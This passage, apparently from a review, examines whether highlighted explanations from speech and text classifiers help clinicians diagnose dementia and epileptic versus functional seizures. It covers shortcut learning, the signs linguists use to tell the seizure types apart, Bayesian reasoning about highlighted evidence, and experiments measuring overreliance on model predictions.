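In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a gradient-based highlight, whether or not people had been told about possible shortcuts. The highlights may have made people somewhat warier, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median below 3 had been told about possible shortcuts and used a method that scores named concepts, such as "tag", instead of areas of the image.

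These were images, and a highlighted sentence is easier to understand than a bright patch on an X-ray, but the depression interviews fit the same pattern. Burdisso and colleagues already suspected Ellie's prompts and had trained a model on them alone before plotting any keywords. They used the plots to locate and explain a problem they had found by other means.

### One patient and many

A shortcut is a relationship between a cue and a diagnosis across a whole dataset, so it can't be recognised reliably from one person. With the Chilean recordings, for example, a clinician who learned that her patient's file had a sampling rate of 11,025 Hz would have no reason to care. A developer who tabulated all 39 files would see that most of the patients and hardly any of the healthy people had that rate, and would know at once that something was wrong. Similarly, Ellie's follow-up questions are unremarkable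 in one interview but form a conspicuous band in a plot of all the interviews.

Developers, unlike clinicians, can therefore collect the highlights from hundreds of recordings and sort them by speaker, time and diagnosis. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), in which Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words in training data, describes revealing word-based shortcuts to developers as a strong use for faithful highlights. It also acknowledges that developers usually don't know the shortcut in advance.

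Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tried to automate the search for shortcuts in audio classifiers. They trained classifiers on everyday sounds in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. For 30 clips of each class, they took the tenth of the recording that most affected the classifier and had six audio language models describe it. Another language model summarised the six descriptions, and they kept the summary only if it matched at least three of them.

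Four of the five classifiers had learned the planted shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of these shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, a bird classifier that relied on wind, it produced only the description "continuous sound". Weaker reliance on the shortcut doesn't explain this, because removing wind lowered the bird classifier's recall by 0.18, compared with 0.08 when the applause classifier lost its laughter. Wind is harder to describe from short fragments, and the hiss of an old tape recorder would probably be harder still. Bolaños and colleagues also found a cue they hadn't planted, the sound of a crowd in the applause clips, so pooling highlights can reveal unexpected cues.

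Developers can also check for artefacts without highlights, by training a model on silence or on the interviewer's words, as the studies above did, or by testing the detector on recordings from another hospital. A good score on silence is a clear warning, and this test would have revealed the problem in the original Pitt recordings. A poor score doesn't rule out artefacts, because some traces of a room or microphone, such as an echo, are stronger when someone is speaking.

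A clinician sees one patient at a time, without a confirmed diagnosis and usually without access to the training data. Seeing many patients may not help her much if she records them all in the same room with the same microphone. If the detector responds to that room, the room will shift every estimate in the same direction, and she will never see a recording without the cue. But she knows things the developer doesn't, such as when the clinic replaced its microphone. The hospital could also record healthy staff of a similar age to the patients in that room before using the detector on patients. If it flagged many of the staff, the recording conditions would be a likely cause.

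## What a clinician can verify from a highlighted passage

Checking a diagnosis by its highlights rests on three premises:

1. The highlighted passage is what the model used.
2. An expert can judge, independently of the model, whether the passage is a sign of the disease.
3. That judgement shows whether the diagnosis is right.

Deletion tests on dementia detectors give good reason to doubt that highlights mark what the model used. But even a perfectly faithful display would help little unless an expert could tell from the highlighted passage whether the diagnosis was right. Seizures are a good test case because neurologists already diagnose them largely from what patients tell them, and linguists have studied these conversations since 1999.

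### How patients describe their seizures

An epileptic seizure comes from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. A functional seizure, also called a dissociative or psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, looks similar but lacks that activity, and most specialists regard it as an involuntary response to distress. Drugs usually control epilepsy, while psychotherapy may help with functional seizures. Schwabe, Howell and Reuber (2007) note in *Differential diagnosis of seizure disorders* that recording a typical seizure on video together with the brain's electrical activity (video-EEG) can make the diagnosis almost certain. However, Jenkins, Cosgrove and colleagues (2016) report in *Neurologists can identify diagnostic linguistic features during routine seizure clinic interactions* that many patients have no access to this test, and that about a third of those tested have no attack during the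 recording. They add that over three-quarters of people with functional seizures are first treated for epilepsy.

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk, including its pauses, restarts and changes of speaker. *Listening to people with seizures* (Schwabe, Reuber and colleagues, 2008) describes two distinct profiles drawn from more than 110 transcripts. People with epilepsy tend to volunteer detailed accounts of what they felt, with many hesitations, repetitions and rewordings as they work to describe it, which linguists call formulation effort. People with functional seizures tend to say less about how a seizure felt and more about where it happened or how it affected their lives. If the doctor asks about a particular seizure, they may resist the question or give a blanket answer such as "I don't notice anything".

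In *Using Conversation Analysis to Distinguish Between Epilepsy and Non-Epileptic Seizures*, Reuber, Monzoni and colleagues (2009) asked two linguists to diagnose 20 patients from videos and transcripts, without medical information. Each linguist's diagnosis matched the video-EEG result for 17 patients. The patients' doctors had diagnosed only eight correctly before admission.

Clinicians can learn to notice the same signs. Jenkins and colleagues gave neurologists a day's training, and six of them then filled in a questionnaire straight after seeing patients. A score based on five of the questions classified 81.8% of 33 patients correctly, although the cut-off came from the same patients. In *The EpiLing-Tool*, Opp, Kreul and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 21 children and adolescents to 75 clinicians, who used a checklist of 16 signs, eight for each diagnosis. Their ratings were correct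 89.0% of the time for epilepsy and 86.9% for functional seizures. This accuracy may be hard to match in an ordinary clinic, because the same very experienced doctor conducted 20 of the 21 interviews.

### What automated versions have achieved

Pevy, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of using an automated analysis of formulation effort*, used seven automatic measures of effort in 45 patients' accounts of their first seizure. A classifier trained on all seven was correct for 71% of the patients. Hesitations and repetitions alone gave an accuracy of 69%, while pauses alone gave 49%, no better than guessing. The median number of hesitations was nine in patients with epilepsy and two in those with functional seizures.

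The classifier may have used sex as a shortcut. Women made up 83% of the functional group and 24% of the epilepsy group, so guessing the diagnosis from sex alone would have been right about 80% of the time. The classifier was not given the patient's sex, but if the men in this sample hesitated more than the women for reasons unrelated to their seizures, the hesitation count would partly reveal it. A clinician who saw "um" highlighted could not tell whether the hesitation reflected the type of seizure or the patient's sex.

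Pevy, Christensen and colleagues (2023) later studied 58 consultations in *Differentiating between epileptic and functional/dissociative seizures using semantic content analysis*. They calculated the share of each patient's words that fell into each of 21 categories, such as sadness, family and the present tense. Five classifiers had accuracies between 62% and 81%, while always answering "epilepsy" would have been right 64% of the time. The paper's figures imply that the classifiers were better at recognising epilepsy, although its text states that all five were better at recognising functional seizures. The best classifier's published rates correspond to correctly identifying 31 of the 37 patients with epilepsy and 16 of the 21 with functional seizures.

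Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, tested GPT-4 on 41 transcripts in which patients answered questions from a "digital doctor" on a screen. GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages correct for each condition) was 57% with no examples and 64% with one example of each condition. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71% on the same transcripts. Newer models might do better, but the neurologists' result matters more here because it shows how much an expert can learn from the words alone.

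### Which signs fit in a highlight

A highlight can mark only something that appears at a specific place in the transcript. The table lists seven signs, six from Opp and colleagues' checklist and one, volunteering symptoms, from Jenkins and colleagues' questionnaire. The last column is an estimate of how much a reader would need in order to recognise each one.

| Sign | Points to | What a reader needs |
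|---|---|---|
| Blanket statement ("I'm gone") | Functional | A phrase and the question before it |
| Effort to describe the experience | Epilepsy | Several sentences, preferably heard |
| Taking back a symptom just described | Functional | The original statement and the retreat from it |
| Symptoms placed in order | Epilepsy | The whole account of a seizure |
| Volunteering symptoms unprompted | Epilepsy | Everything since the opening question |
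| Never discussing ways to stop a seizure | Functional | The whole consultation |
| Growing irritation in the doctor | Functional | The doctor's own experience |

Blanket statements such as "I can't remember anything" are the easiest to highlight, but even these are ambiguous. Someone with generalised epilepsy typically loses consciousness without warning, so the statement may be accurate. Opp and colleagues expected this to mislead their raters, but the raters recognised generalised epilepsy as reliably as other kinds. They suggest that a patient's effort to describe the seizure matters more than the number of details. Someone reading one highlighted line cannot notice that effort the way a rater hearing the whole conversation can.

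The word categories that Pevy and colleagues used in 2023 are even harder to display. Present-tense verbs made up about 13% of the words spoken by a typical patient with functional seizures, compared with 10.5% for a typical patient with epilepsy. Software could highlight every present-tense verb, but no single verb would indicate either diagnosis. Several categories also helped the classifiers even though the two groups hardly differed on them, possibly because the categories were informative in combination.

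Experts do not always agree about single signs either. The two linguists in the 2009 study gave the same rating on 67% of 340 judgements of individual features. They directly contradicted each other on 3.5%, so in most of the other disagreements one saw a sign and the other saw nothing either way. Both were better at diagnosing the patient than this level of agreement would suggest, presumably because they could weigh many features together. A clinician checking a highlighted passage has to judge single features, on which the linguists were less consistent.

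The model's diagnosis may influence how a clinician judges a highlighted passage. Opp and colleagues found that raters tended to tick nearly all the signs for one diagnosis and few for the other, even when their diagnosis was wrong. They suspect that raters formed an early opinion and then scored the remaining signs to fit it. A neurologist who has already seen "functional seizure, 85%" on the screen could easily interpret a highlighted phrase to fit that diagnosis.

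Opinions about what counts as a sign also change. Earlier research found that the two groups used different metaphors for their seizures, but Opp and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which metaphors did not distinguish the groups. *Getting more out of the history* (Reuber and Plug, 2007) reports that tongue-biting does not separate the two conditions, yet the newer checklist counts a bite on the side of the tongue as evidence of epilepsy. Both could be right if the position of the bite matters, but a highlight on "I bit my tongue" would not show where the bite was.

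### From a genuine sign to a diagnosis

Suppose the neurologist correctly recognises the highlighted phrase as a sign of functional seizures. How much this supports the diagnosis depends on how common the sign is in each condition. Write $F$ for functional seizures, $E$ for epilepsy and $s$ for the sign. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid s)}{P(E \mid s)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(s \mid F)}{P(s \mid E)}$$

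In the study by Opp and colleagues, raters ticked each sign of functional seizures in 45% to 69% of their ratings of patients with functional seizures and in 4% to 17% of their ratings of patients with epilepsy. A sign with rates of 60% and 10% multiplies the odds of functional seizures by six. This raises a starting probability of 50% to 86%, and one of 20% to 60%. The neurologist was right about the sign in both cases, but a substantial chance of epilepsy remains, and untreated epilepsy can be fatal.

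The clinician must also avoid counting the passage twice. The model's estimate already includes the passage's effect, so if she raises the estimate because she agrees that the passage is relevant, she uses the same evidence again. Her agreement does make it less likely that the model responded to something irrelevant, which is a good reason to keep the estimate as it is.

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that even a full transcript may give a clinician little certainty about the diagnosis. Their three neurologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, had balanced accuracies of 62%, 72% and 80%, and all three were right on only 18 of the 41 cases. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the recorded diagnoses, since some participants had reported their own. But Ford and colleagues also think the accounts lacked pivotal clinical information. The accounts in those 18 cases had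 a median of 684 words, compared with 304 in the others. Highlighting only marks words already in the transcript, so it can't supply information the patient left out.

### Passages that mislead

Healthy people also use vague phrases, so a single highlighted one is hard to interpret when assessing dementia. Suppose 5% of a healthy person's utterances contain a phrase like "the thing there", compared with 15% of a patient's. Finding such a phrase in an utterance chosen at random favours dementia by three to one. But a display searches the whole transcript for suspicious phrases. Over 20 utterances, 64% of healthy people and 96% of patients would say at least one, if utterances are independent, so finding one favours dementia by only 1.5 to one. The useful evidence is how often the patient speaks vaguely, which a clinician cannot tell from one highlighted phrase.

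Dialect can make ordinary speech look like a symptom. "The dishes need washed" is normal grammar in western Pennsylvania, where the Pitt corpus was collected, but a neurologist from elsewhere might think the patient had dropped a word. Education causes a similar problem. A small vocabulary may be a worrying change in a retired lawyer but normal for someone who left school at 14. One recording does not show how either of them spoke ten years ago, though a relative could probably describe it.

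The display can also leave out evidence against the diagnosis. A patient with epilepsy might first say "I'm just gone" and then, three minutes later, struggle through a careful account of a rising feeling in his stomach, followed by a strange taste and then nothing. A display that colours only the evidence for functional seizures would mark the first remark and leave the account blank. If the remark multiplies the odds of functional seizures by six and the account divides them by six, a neurologist who started at a probability of 50% should stay there, but if she reads only the highlight she will be at 86%.

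The diagnosis can also be correct when the highlight is irrelevant. Suppose the model correctly detects functional seizures and the display marks "on the bus". The neurologist can see that these words are not a sign of anything, but she should not conclude that the patient has epilepsy, because a bad reason does not make the conclusion false. She should diagnose the patient as she would have without the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this situation "right for the wrong reason" and points out that even someone who avoids wrongly rejecting the answer saves no time, because they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

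### The verifiability thesis

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a solution, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, anyone can check it in seconds. This check can confirm that a solution exists but can't rule one out, because another path may work even if the drawn one runs into a wall.

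A highlighted passage is sometimes enough to verify an answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles the question. A highlighted passage can't settle whether a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may contradict it. In Fok and Weld's example, the highlighted text praises the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Diagnosis from speech has the same problem and is harder, because neurologists who read entire seizure transcripts often still did not know the diagnosis, while anyone who reads the whole review knows the reviewer's verdict.

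To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research and ask whether a person with an AI adviser did better than either the person or the AI alone. They attribute this result to the explanation in five cases, and they class all five as allowing verification. They think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision.

They accept that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious fault, such as a lung-cancer detector highlighting something outside the lungs. They expect such cases to be rare, though, because a wrong answer often comes with a plausible explanation. They limit their thesis to decisions about individual cases, and think explanations may be more useful to developers and auditors.

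One objection is that the thesis may be circular. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published, and written rationales appear on both sides of their division. Without a separate test of verifiability, almost any success could be counted as verification after the fact. This objection weakens the general thesis more than its application to diagnosis, because the reasons for doubting that a highlight can settle a diagnosis do not depend on their table.

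The standard may also be too high for medicine. Doctors rarely have proof, and a passage that raises a probability from 50% to 86% could justify ordering a video-EEG. A tool could also help a family doctor without making her outperform both the model alone and her own unaided judgment, and Fok and Weld agree that such assistance can be useful.

A highlighted passage that contains good evidence is worth reading whether or not the model used it, so a display could work as a search tool even if it didn't show what drove the diagnosis. But a clinician could not then dismiss a diagnosis because the highlighted passage looked irrelevant, since the diagnosis might rest on better evidence that wasn't highlighted.

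### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to show the evidence on both sides. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. In their maze example, a path to one exit is little help to a reader who wants to know which of three exits is nearest, but the shortest path to each exit lets the reader compare them. A transcript display could use one colour for words that raised the estimate and another for words that lowered it.

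The checklist study gives some indirect support for this. Opp and colleagues first treated a rating as inconclusive only if it had equal numbers of signs for the two diagnoses. They then also counted any rating with at least two signs for each diagnosis as inconclusive. This reclassified 41 ratings, 29 of which had been wrong, and cut the total number of errors from 56 to 27 out of 646. Mixed evidence was therefore a strong warning of error, although they chose the rule after seeing the results. A display of the model's evidence would give this warning only if the model had used the opposing signs. If the model ignored the patient's account of the rising feeling, a faithful display would not highlight that account.

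Replaying the audio would help clinicians check signs that depend on how a patient speaks. Opp and colleagues report that professionals who are not used to reading transcripts need to hear the recording. An "um" said while searching for a word sounds different from one that fills time. The recording would also reveal words that the speech recogniser got wrong. Playback should probably start with the doctor's question, because a series of narrow questions gives a patient little chance to volunteer anything.

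Keeping the full transcript in view would let the clinician look for topics the patient never raised and evidence the model did not use. At 240 words a minute, she could read a typical transcript from Ford and colleagues in under two minutes, and the patient's side of a typical consultation in the 2023 study in five or six, so the highlights would save her very little time. If she read the transcript and noted her own opinion before seeing the model's output, her judgement would also be independent of the model.

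Comparison with similar patients would address the problems of vague phrases and dialect more directly. The display could show how often people of the same age, education and region say "the thing there", with and without the disease. For seizures, the best classifier in the 2023 study already finds the earlier patients whose word percentages are closest to the new patient's and bases its prediction on their diagnoses. A display could name those patients and play their consultations, which would show the neurologist the actual basis of the prediction. The neurologist might not hear any resemblance, because the classifier matches people on 21 word percentages. The collection also contains only 21 people with functional seizures, so a search for patients of the same age, education and dialect might find nobody.

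## Experiments in which people judged cases with highlights

Researchers test whether highlights help or mislead by having people judge cases with and without them, then comparing their answers with the true diagnoses. Checking that a highlight shows what drove the network's diagnosis isn't enough, because it might still mislead a clinician, who might also be helped by an inaccurate highlight that prompts her to reread the right paragraph.

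### Three groups and enough wrong predictions

To show that highlights help, an experiment needs three groups of readers who judge the same cases. One group works unaided, one sees the model's prediction, and one sees the prediction with highlights. If the highlight group does better than the unaided group, the prediction and highlights together help, but the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. The effect of the highlights is the difference between the prediction-only group and the highlight group. If one of these two groups sees the model's confidence, the other has to see it too.

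The model must also be wrong often enough to measure overreliance, which means accepting its output when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right in a share $q$ of the cases. Highlights raise the readers' accuracy by $g$ on those cases and lower it by $l$ on the cases where the model is wrong. The net change is

$$\Delta = q\,g - (1-q)\,l$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, a one-point gain in readers' accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels a nine-point loss on the cases it gets wrong. A study could therefore find no change in average accuracy even though readers accepted many more wrong diagnoses. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which the advice was always correct, a design that would make a display look ideal if it persuaded people to accept any advice.

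Measuring overreliance requires many judgements. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong predictions without highlights and 55% with them. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 170 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If the model errs in 15% of cases, each group must make more than 1,100 judgements in total, and more if each reader judges many cases. Researchers can reduce this total by including a higher proportion of cases that the model gets wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a randomised study of 22 physicians, the program's list omitted the correct diagnosis for eight of the 16 patients. However, readers who notice frequent errors may become warier than they would be in a clinic.

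Another useful control is to give some readers false highlights. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test on ten cases, using explanations that paired each factor with another factor's contribution. The doctors did not know that these explanations were faulty. If readers do equally well with true and false highlights, the content of the highlights is not helping them.

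### Epilepsy notes with the top sentences marked

In *EpiScreen*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) had neurologists use highlights to distinguish epilepsy from functional seizures. Their model classifies clinical notes rather than speech transcripts. The notes in this experiment came from a Boston hospital and averaged about 1,200 words. The researchers processed them to reflect what doctors knew before the diagnosis, and used Integrated Gradients to score each sentence.

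Two residents (doctors training in neurology) and two attendings (neurologists with more than ten years' experience) judged 300 notes. Each pair agreed on a single diagnosis per note, once unaided and once with the model's label and the sentence scores. The residents' accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.880 and the attendings' from 0.817 to 0.893. The model alone scored 0.810. Zhou and colleagues report the best improvement over unaided clinicians as an absolute gain of 10.9%, but this is the residents' relative gain, and their absolute gain was 8.7 percentage points.

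The published figures imply the following numbers of errors:

| Readers | Epilepsy judged functional | Functional judged epilepsy | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, unaided | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Residents, aided | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Attendings, unaided | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| Attendings, aided | 13 | 19 | 32 |

About 230 of the 300 patients had epilepsy, so always answering "epilepsy" would be right 77% of the time, close to the unaided neurologists' accuracy. The attendings' improvement on functional seizures is therefore more impressive than their overall accuracy suggests. Without the model's help, they misdiagnosed more than half of the roughly 70 patients with functional seizures as having epilepsy, and with it they misdiagnosed about a quarter.

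The neurologists did not always copy the model. The model made 57 errors and the aided attendings made 32, so the attendings must have rejected at least 25 of its wrong answers. The residents also seem to have chosen well when they disagreed with it. If their unaided mistakes were unrelated to the model's, their unaided answers would have differed from the model's on about 95 notes. To reach 88% accuracy, they would have had to get about 71 of these right, whereas tossing a coin would have given them about 48.

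The highlights may have helped the residents choose, but the study cannot show this because no group saw the label alone. Residents who trusted their own judgement when they felt sure, and followed the label when they did not, might have done equally well without highlights. Rereading the same notes may also have helped, and the description of the method does not give the order of the two readings or the time between them. Each pair gave one joint answer, so the results come from only two sets of readers. The significance tests show that the gain would probably hold for other notes, but not that it would hold for other neurologists.

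The marked sentences also differ from anything in a recording of a patient describing a picture. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, five of the ten top sentences describe the patient's attacks. The others include two EEG findings, a diagnosis of disease in the brain's small blood vessels, and a childhood fall from a horse with a head injury. A neurologist knows how to interpret a head injury, so if she missed it in a long note, a highlight would give her a fact she can use. In a short transcript, she could easily find a phrase like "the thing there" herself, but would have trouble interpreting it.

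Both EEG sentences report slow background activity, which the notes describe as a sign of encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function, rather than epilepsy in particular. A reader who saw "abnormal EEG" highlighted next to the label "epilepsy" could give the finding too much weight. Zhou and colleagues argue that showing explanations lets neurologists appraise the model's outputs "instead of accepting them blindly", but they did not report how often the neurologists accepted the model's errors.

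### A seizure score without highlights

A study led from the University of Pittsburgh, *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* (Kerr, McFarlane and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much a prediction without highlights can help. The researchers prepared written histories of 117 adults whose diagnoses rested on video-EEG. Of these, 85 had epilepsy, 26 had functional seizures, four had both and two had another physical cause. Readers chose a diagnosis from the history, saw the output of the Functional Seizures Likelihood Score, which gave only the most likely diagnosis and its probability, and chose again. The score is a weighted combination of facts from a standard interview.

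The 163 readers ranged from epilepsy specialists to patients and advocates, and made 1,142 judgements in all. Epilepsy specialists were right 67% of the time from the history alone. Always choosing epilepsy would have been right 73% of the time, but would have missed every patient who had only functional seizures. The score alone was right 76% of the time.

Kerr and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the readers into six groups by performance:

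| Group | History only | History and score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| Near highest | 67% | 82% | +15 |
| Intermediate (a) | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Intermediate (b) | 59% | 55% | −4 |
| Average | 41% | 60% | +19 |
| Poor | 28% | 27% | −1 |

A reader counted as *persuaded* if she dropped a wrong diagnosis for the score's correct one, and as *misled* if she dropped a correct diagnosis for the score's wrong one. In the average group, persuasion added 21 points to accuracy and being misled subtracted four. The near-highest group was persuaded but never misled. Some readers therefore seem to know when to change their minds even when they see only a probability. Readers also often resisted correct scores. When a reader was wrong and the score was right, the reader changed the diagnosis in only 30% to 45% of cases.

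The gains in the table probably exaggerate the benefit. The model sorted readers partly by how well they did with the score, and the median reader judged only four cases, so readers who improved by luck could easily end up in the same group. The paper also gives the average group's starting accuracy as 41% in one place and 44% in another. The press release from UPMC, the Pittsburgh medical centre, states that the tool improved accuracy for 66% of reviewers, but the paper reports that 66% of readers belonged to the two groups whose average accuracy rose.

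*Quantifying the Impact of Computer-aided Diagnostic Score on the Diagnosis*, an earlier conference abstract by McFarlane, Allas and colleagues, avoids this problem by dividing the readers according to their training. The score appeared in half of the cases. With it, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7% for people who did not specialise in seizures and stayed at 68% for those who did. The best readers' diagnoses agreed only modestly with the score (a kappa of 0.32), which does not fit well with UPMC's explanation that the tool largely repeated what experts already knew. The score could have helped the best readers, but they did not recognise when to use it.

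### Clinicians with a biased model

Clinicians should distrust a prediction when the highlight marks something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

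Each participant was to judge two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model with a deliberate systematic bias. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the X-ray explaining each prediction. The design therefore covers all three conditions (no model, predictions alone, and predictions with an explanation) and includes many wrong predictions.

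Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations therefore recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little or done slight harm, but even the interval's upper limit is less than two-thirds of the loss.

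The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the heatmaps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Highlights should be most useful in this situation, because the model is wrong and the highlight looks wrong, but clinicians still followed the model too often. A patch on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a highlighted sentence, so highlights may work better on transcripts than this result suggests. But the room noise and microphone differences that mislead speech models are at least as hard to interpret as bone density.

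In another experiment on medical images, 35 neurosurgeons examined 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with a gradient-based highlight as well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives their accuracy as 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant, and part of it could come from seeing the scan again, because the highlights always came last. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

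### Highlighted reviews and social media posts

Most experiments with highlighted text have used tasks that need no medical training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had online workers decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. They picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the model was right on 84%, about as often as the workers, and paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the model. Some workers judged the reviews alone, some saw the model's prediction and confidence, and others also saw highlights, most of them from LIME. Each condition had about 100 people.

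On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Adding highlights made no significant difference on either the beer reviews or the book reviews. Highlights increased accuracy when the model was right, but on the beer reviews they lowered it when the model was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled, as the formula for $\Delta$ allows. Bansal and colleagues used written arguments for law-school entrance questions because highlighting did not suit that task, and the arguments had the same two effects.

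Bansal and colleagues also tested two changes that people have proposed for clinical displays. The first was to highlight evidence for both answers in different colours. In a pilot study this made people somewhat less likely to follow the model's mistakes, but in the main study it did no better overall than highlighting evidence for only one answer. For the second, one of the researchers marked a short, convincing phrase for each answer by hand, which should be more sensible than anything LIME produces. This did not raise accuracy significantly either, but on the beer reviews 70% of people rated the assistance useful when it included these phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the prediction and confidence.

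The model's confidence was a better warning of errors than the highlights were. Seven of its eight errors on each set of reviews were among its 25 least confident predictions, so a person who carefully checked only those 25 could have caught nearly all the errors. The original model's confidence values were unreliable, so the researchers corrected them first, and a dementia detector would need the same correction.

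Earlier studies seemed more favourable because the models were much better than the people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Bansal and colleagues give the accuracy as 51.1% for people alone, 87.0% for the model and 74.6% for people with the model's help. People alone did little better than chance, so anything that made them follow the model more would have improved their accuracy, and accepting every prediction would have raised it to 87.0%.

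Highlights do not always increase agreement with the model. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), people predicted whether others would consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on agreement with the model, but they changed which errors people made and reduced mental effort. Less effort would be welcome in a busy clinic if accuracy held up, but it might also mean that people were checking less.

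### How readers misjudge the colours

Readers have to interpret even a perfect attribution score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 coloured sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The colours were random, so a word's length or meaning gave no information about its score. If people read the display correctly, only colour strength should have affected their 7,500 ratings.

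People also rated short words as less important than long words in the same colour, probably because a long word makes a larger coloured patch. Words with strong emotional content got higher ratings, as did words in short sentences. Capital letters, a word's grammatical role and its position in the sentence also affected ratings, and ratings drifted as people worked through the 150 sentences. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used SHAP scores on longer Wikipedia texts and again found effects of word length, capitals, grammatical role and order of presentation, so these effects do not depend on random colours.

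Several signs of dementia are short words, such as "uh", "um" and "she". If clinicians read colours as these workers did, they would underrate a highlighted "uh" and overrate a highlighted "curtains" with the same score. They may also overrate a long, harmless sentence because it fills more of the screen than a short utterance such as "the thing there". Schuff and colleagues suspect that people also judge a word by whether they would have found it important themselves. A neurologist might then see her own idea of dementia in the display, even if the model responded mainly to other words.

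Replacing the colours with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, because a bar's height does not depend on the word's width. Adjusting the colours to correct for predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time. Designers of transcript displays could easily make both changes. However, the participants were not clinicians, and they rated how important words were to the model but made no decisions, so it is uncertain how much these misreadings would affect a diagnosis.

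### Why the results differ

The table lists the main accuracy figures in percent. The figures for Jabbour and colleagues come from adding the reported changes to the unaided accuracy.

| Study and readers | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, residents | 79.3 | – | 88.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, attendings | 81.7 | – | 89.3 |
| McFarlane and colleagues, non-specialists | 51.7 | 56.7 | – |
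| McFarlane and colleagues, seizure specialists | 68.2 | 68.0 | – |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 82 | 89 | 88 |

In the four rows with all three conditions, showing the prediction alone changed accuracy by −11.3 to +7 points, and adding highlights changed it by a further −1 to about +2 points. EpiScreen had the largest improvements in the table, but it could not separate the effect of the prediction from that of the highlights. On this evidence, most of its gain probably came from the prediction or from reading the notes twice, though testing a group shown only the prediction could still show otherwise.

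Differences in the model's error rate explain much of the disagreement between favourable and unfavourable studies. Accepting the model's advice more often helps people when the advice is always right, as in the strep-throat experiment, or much more accurate than their own judgement, as with the hotel reviews, but harms them when it is often wrong. The error rate can also change after a hospital starts using a detector. A model that was right on 90% of test recordings may do much worse with a new microphone, and clinicians who learned to accept its highlights when it was accurate would then accept its errors too.

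Expertise affects how much people gain from a model's output, but not consistently. Non-specialists gained from the seizure score while specialists did not. But the neurosurgeons gained five points from a prediction, and EpiScreen's attendings gained almost as much as its residents. The gain may depend more on whether the reader and the model make different mistakes. The model was right about many of the beer reviews that people found hard, so its predictions helped a lot. There were fewer such cases among the book reviews, and people gained only about 2%.

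The book reviews were also one of the few cases in which highlights helped people when the model was wrong. On the reviews it got wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious mistakes and relied on the model less from then on. Participants also learned the correct answer after every review. A neurologist may wait months for video-EEG to confirm a diagnosis, and a dementia specialist may wait years to see whether a patient declines, so neither would learn as quickly when to ignore the display.

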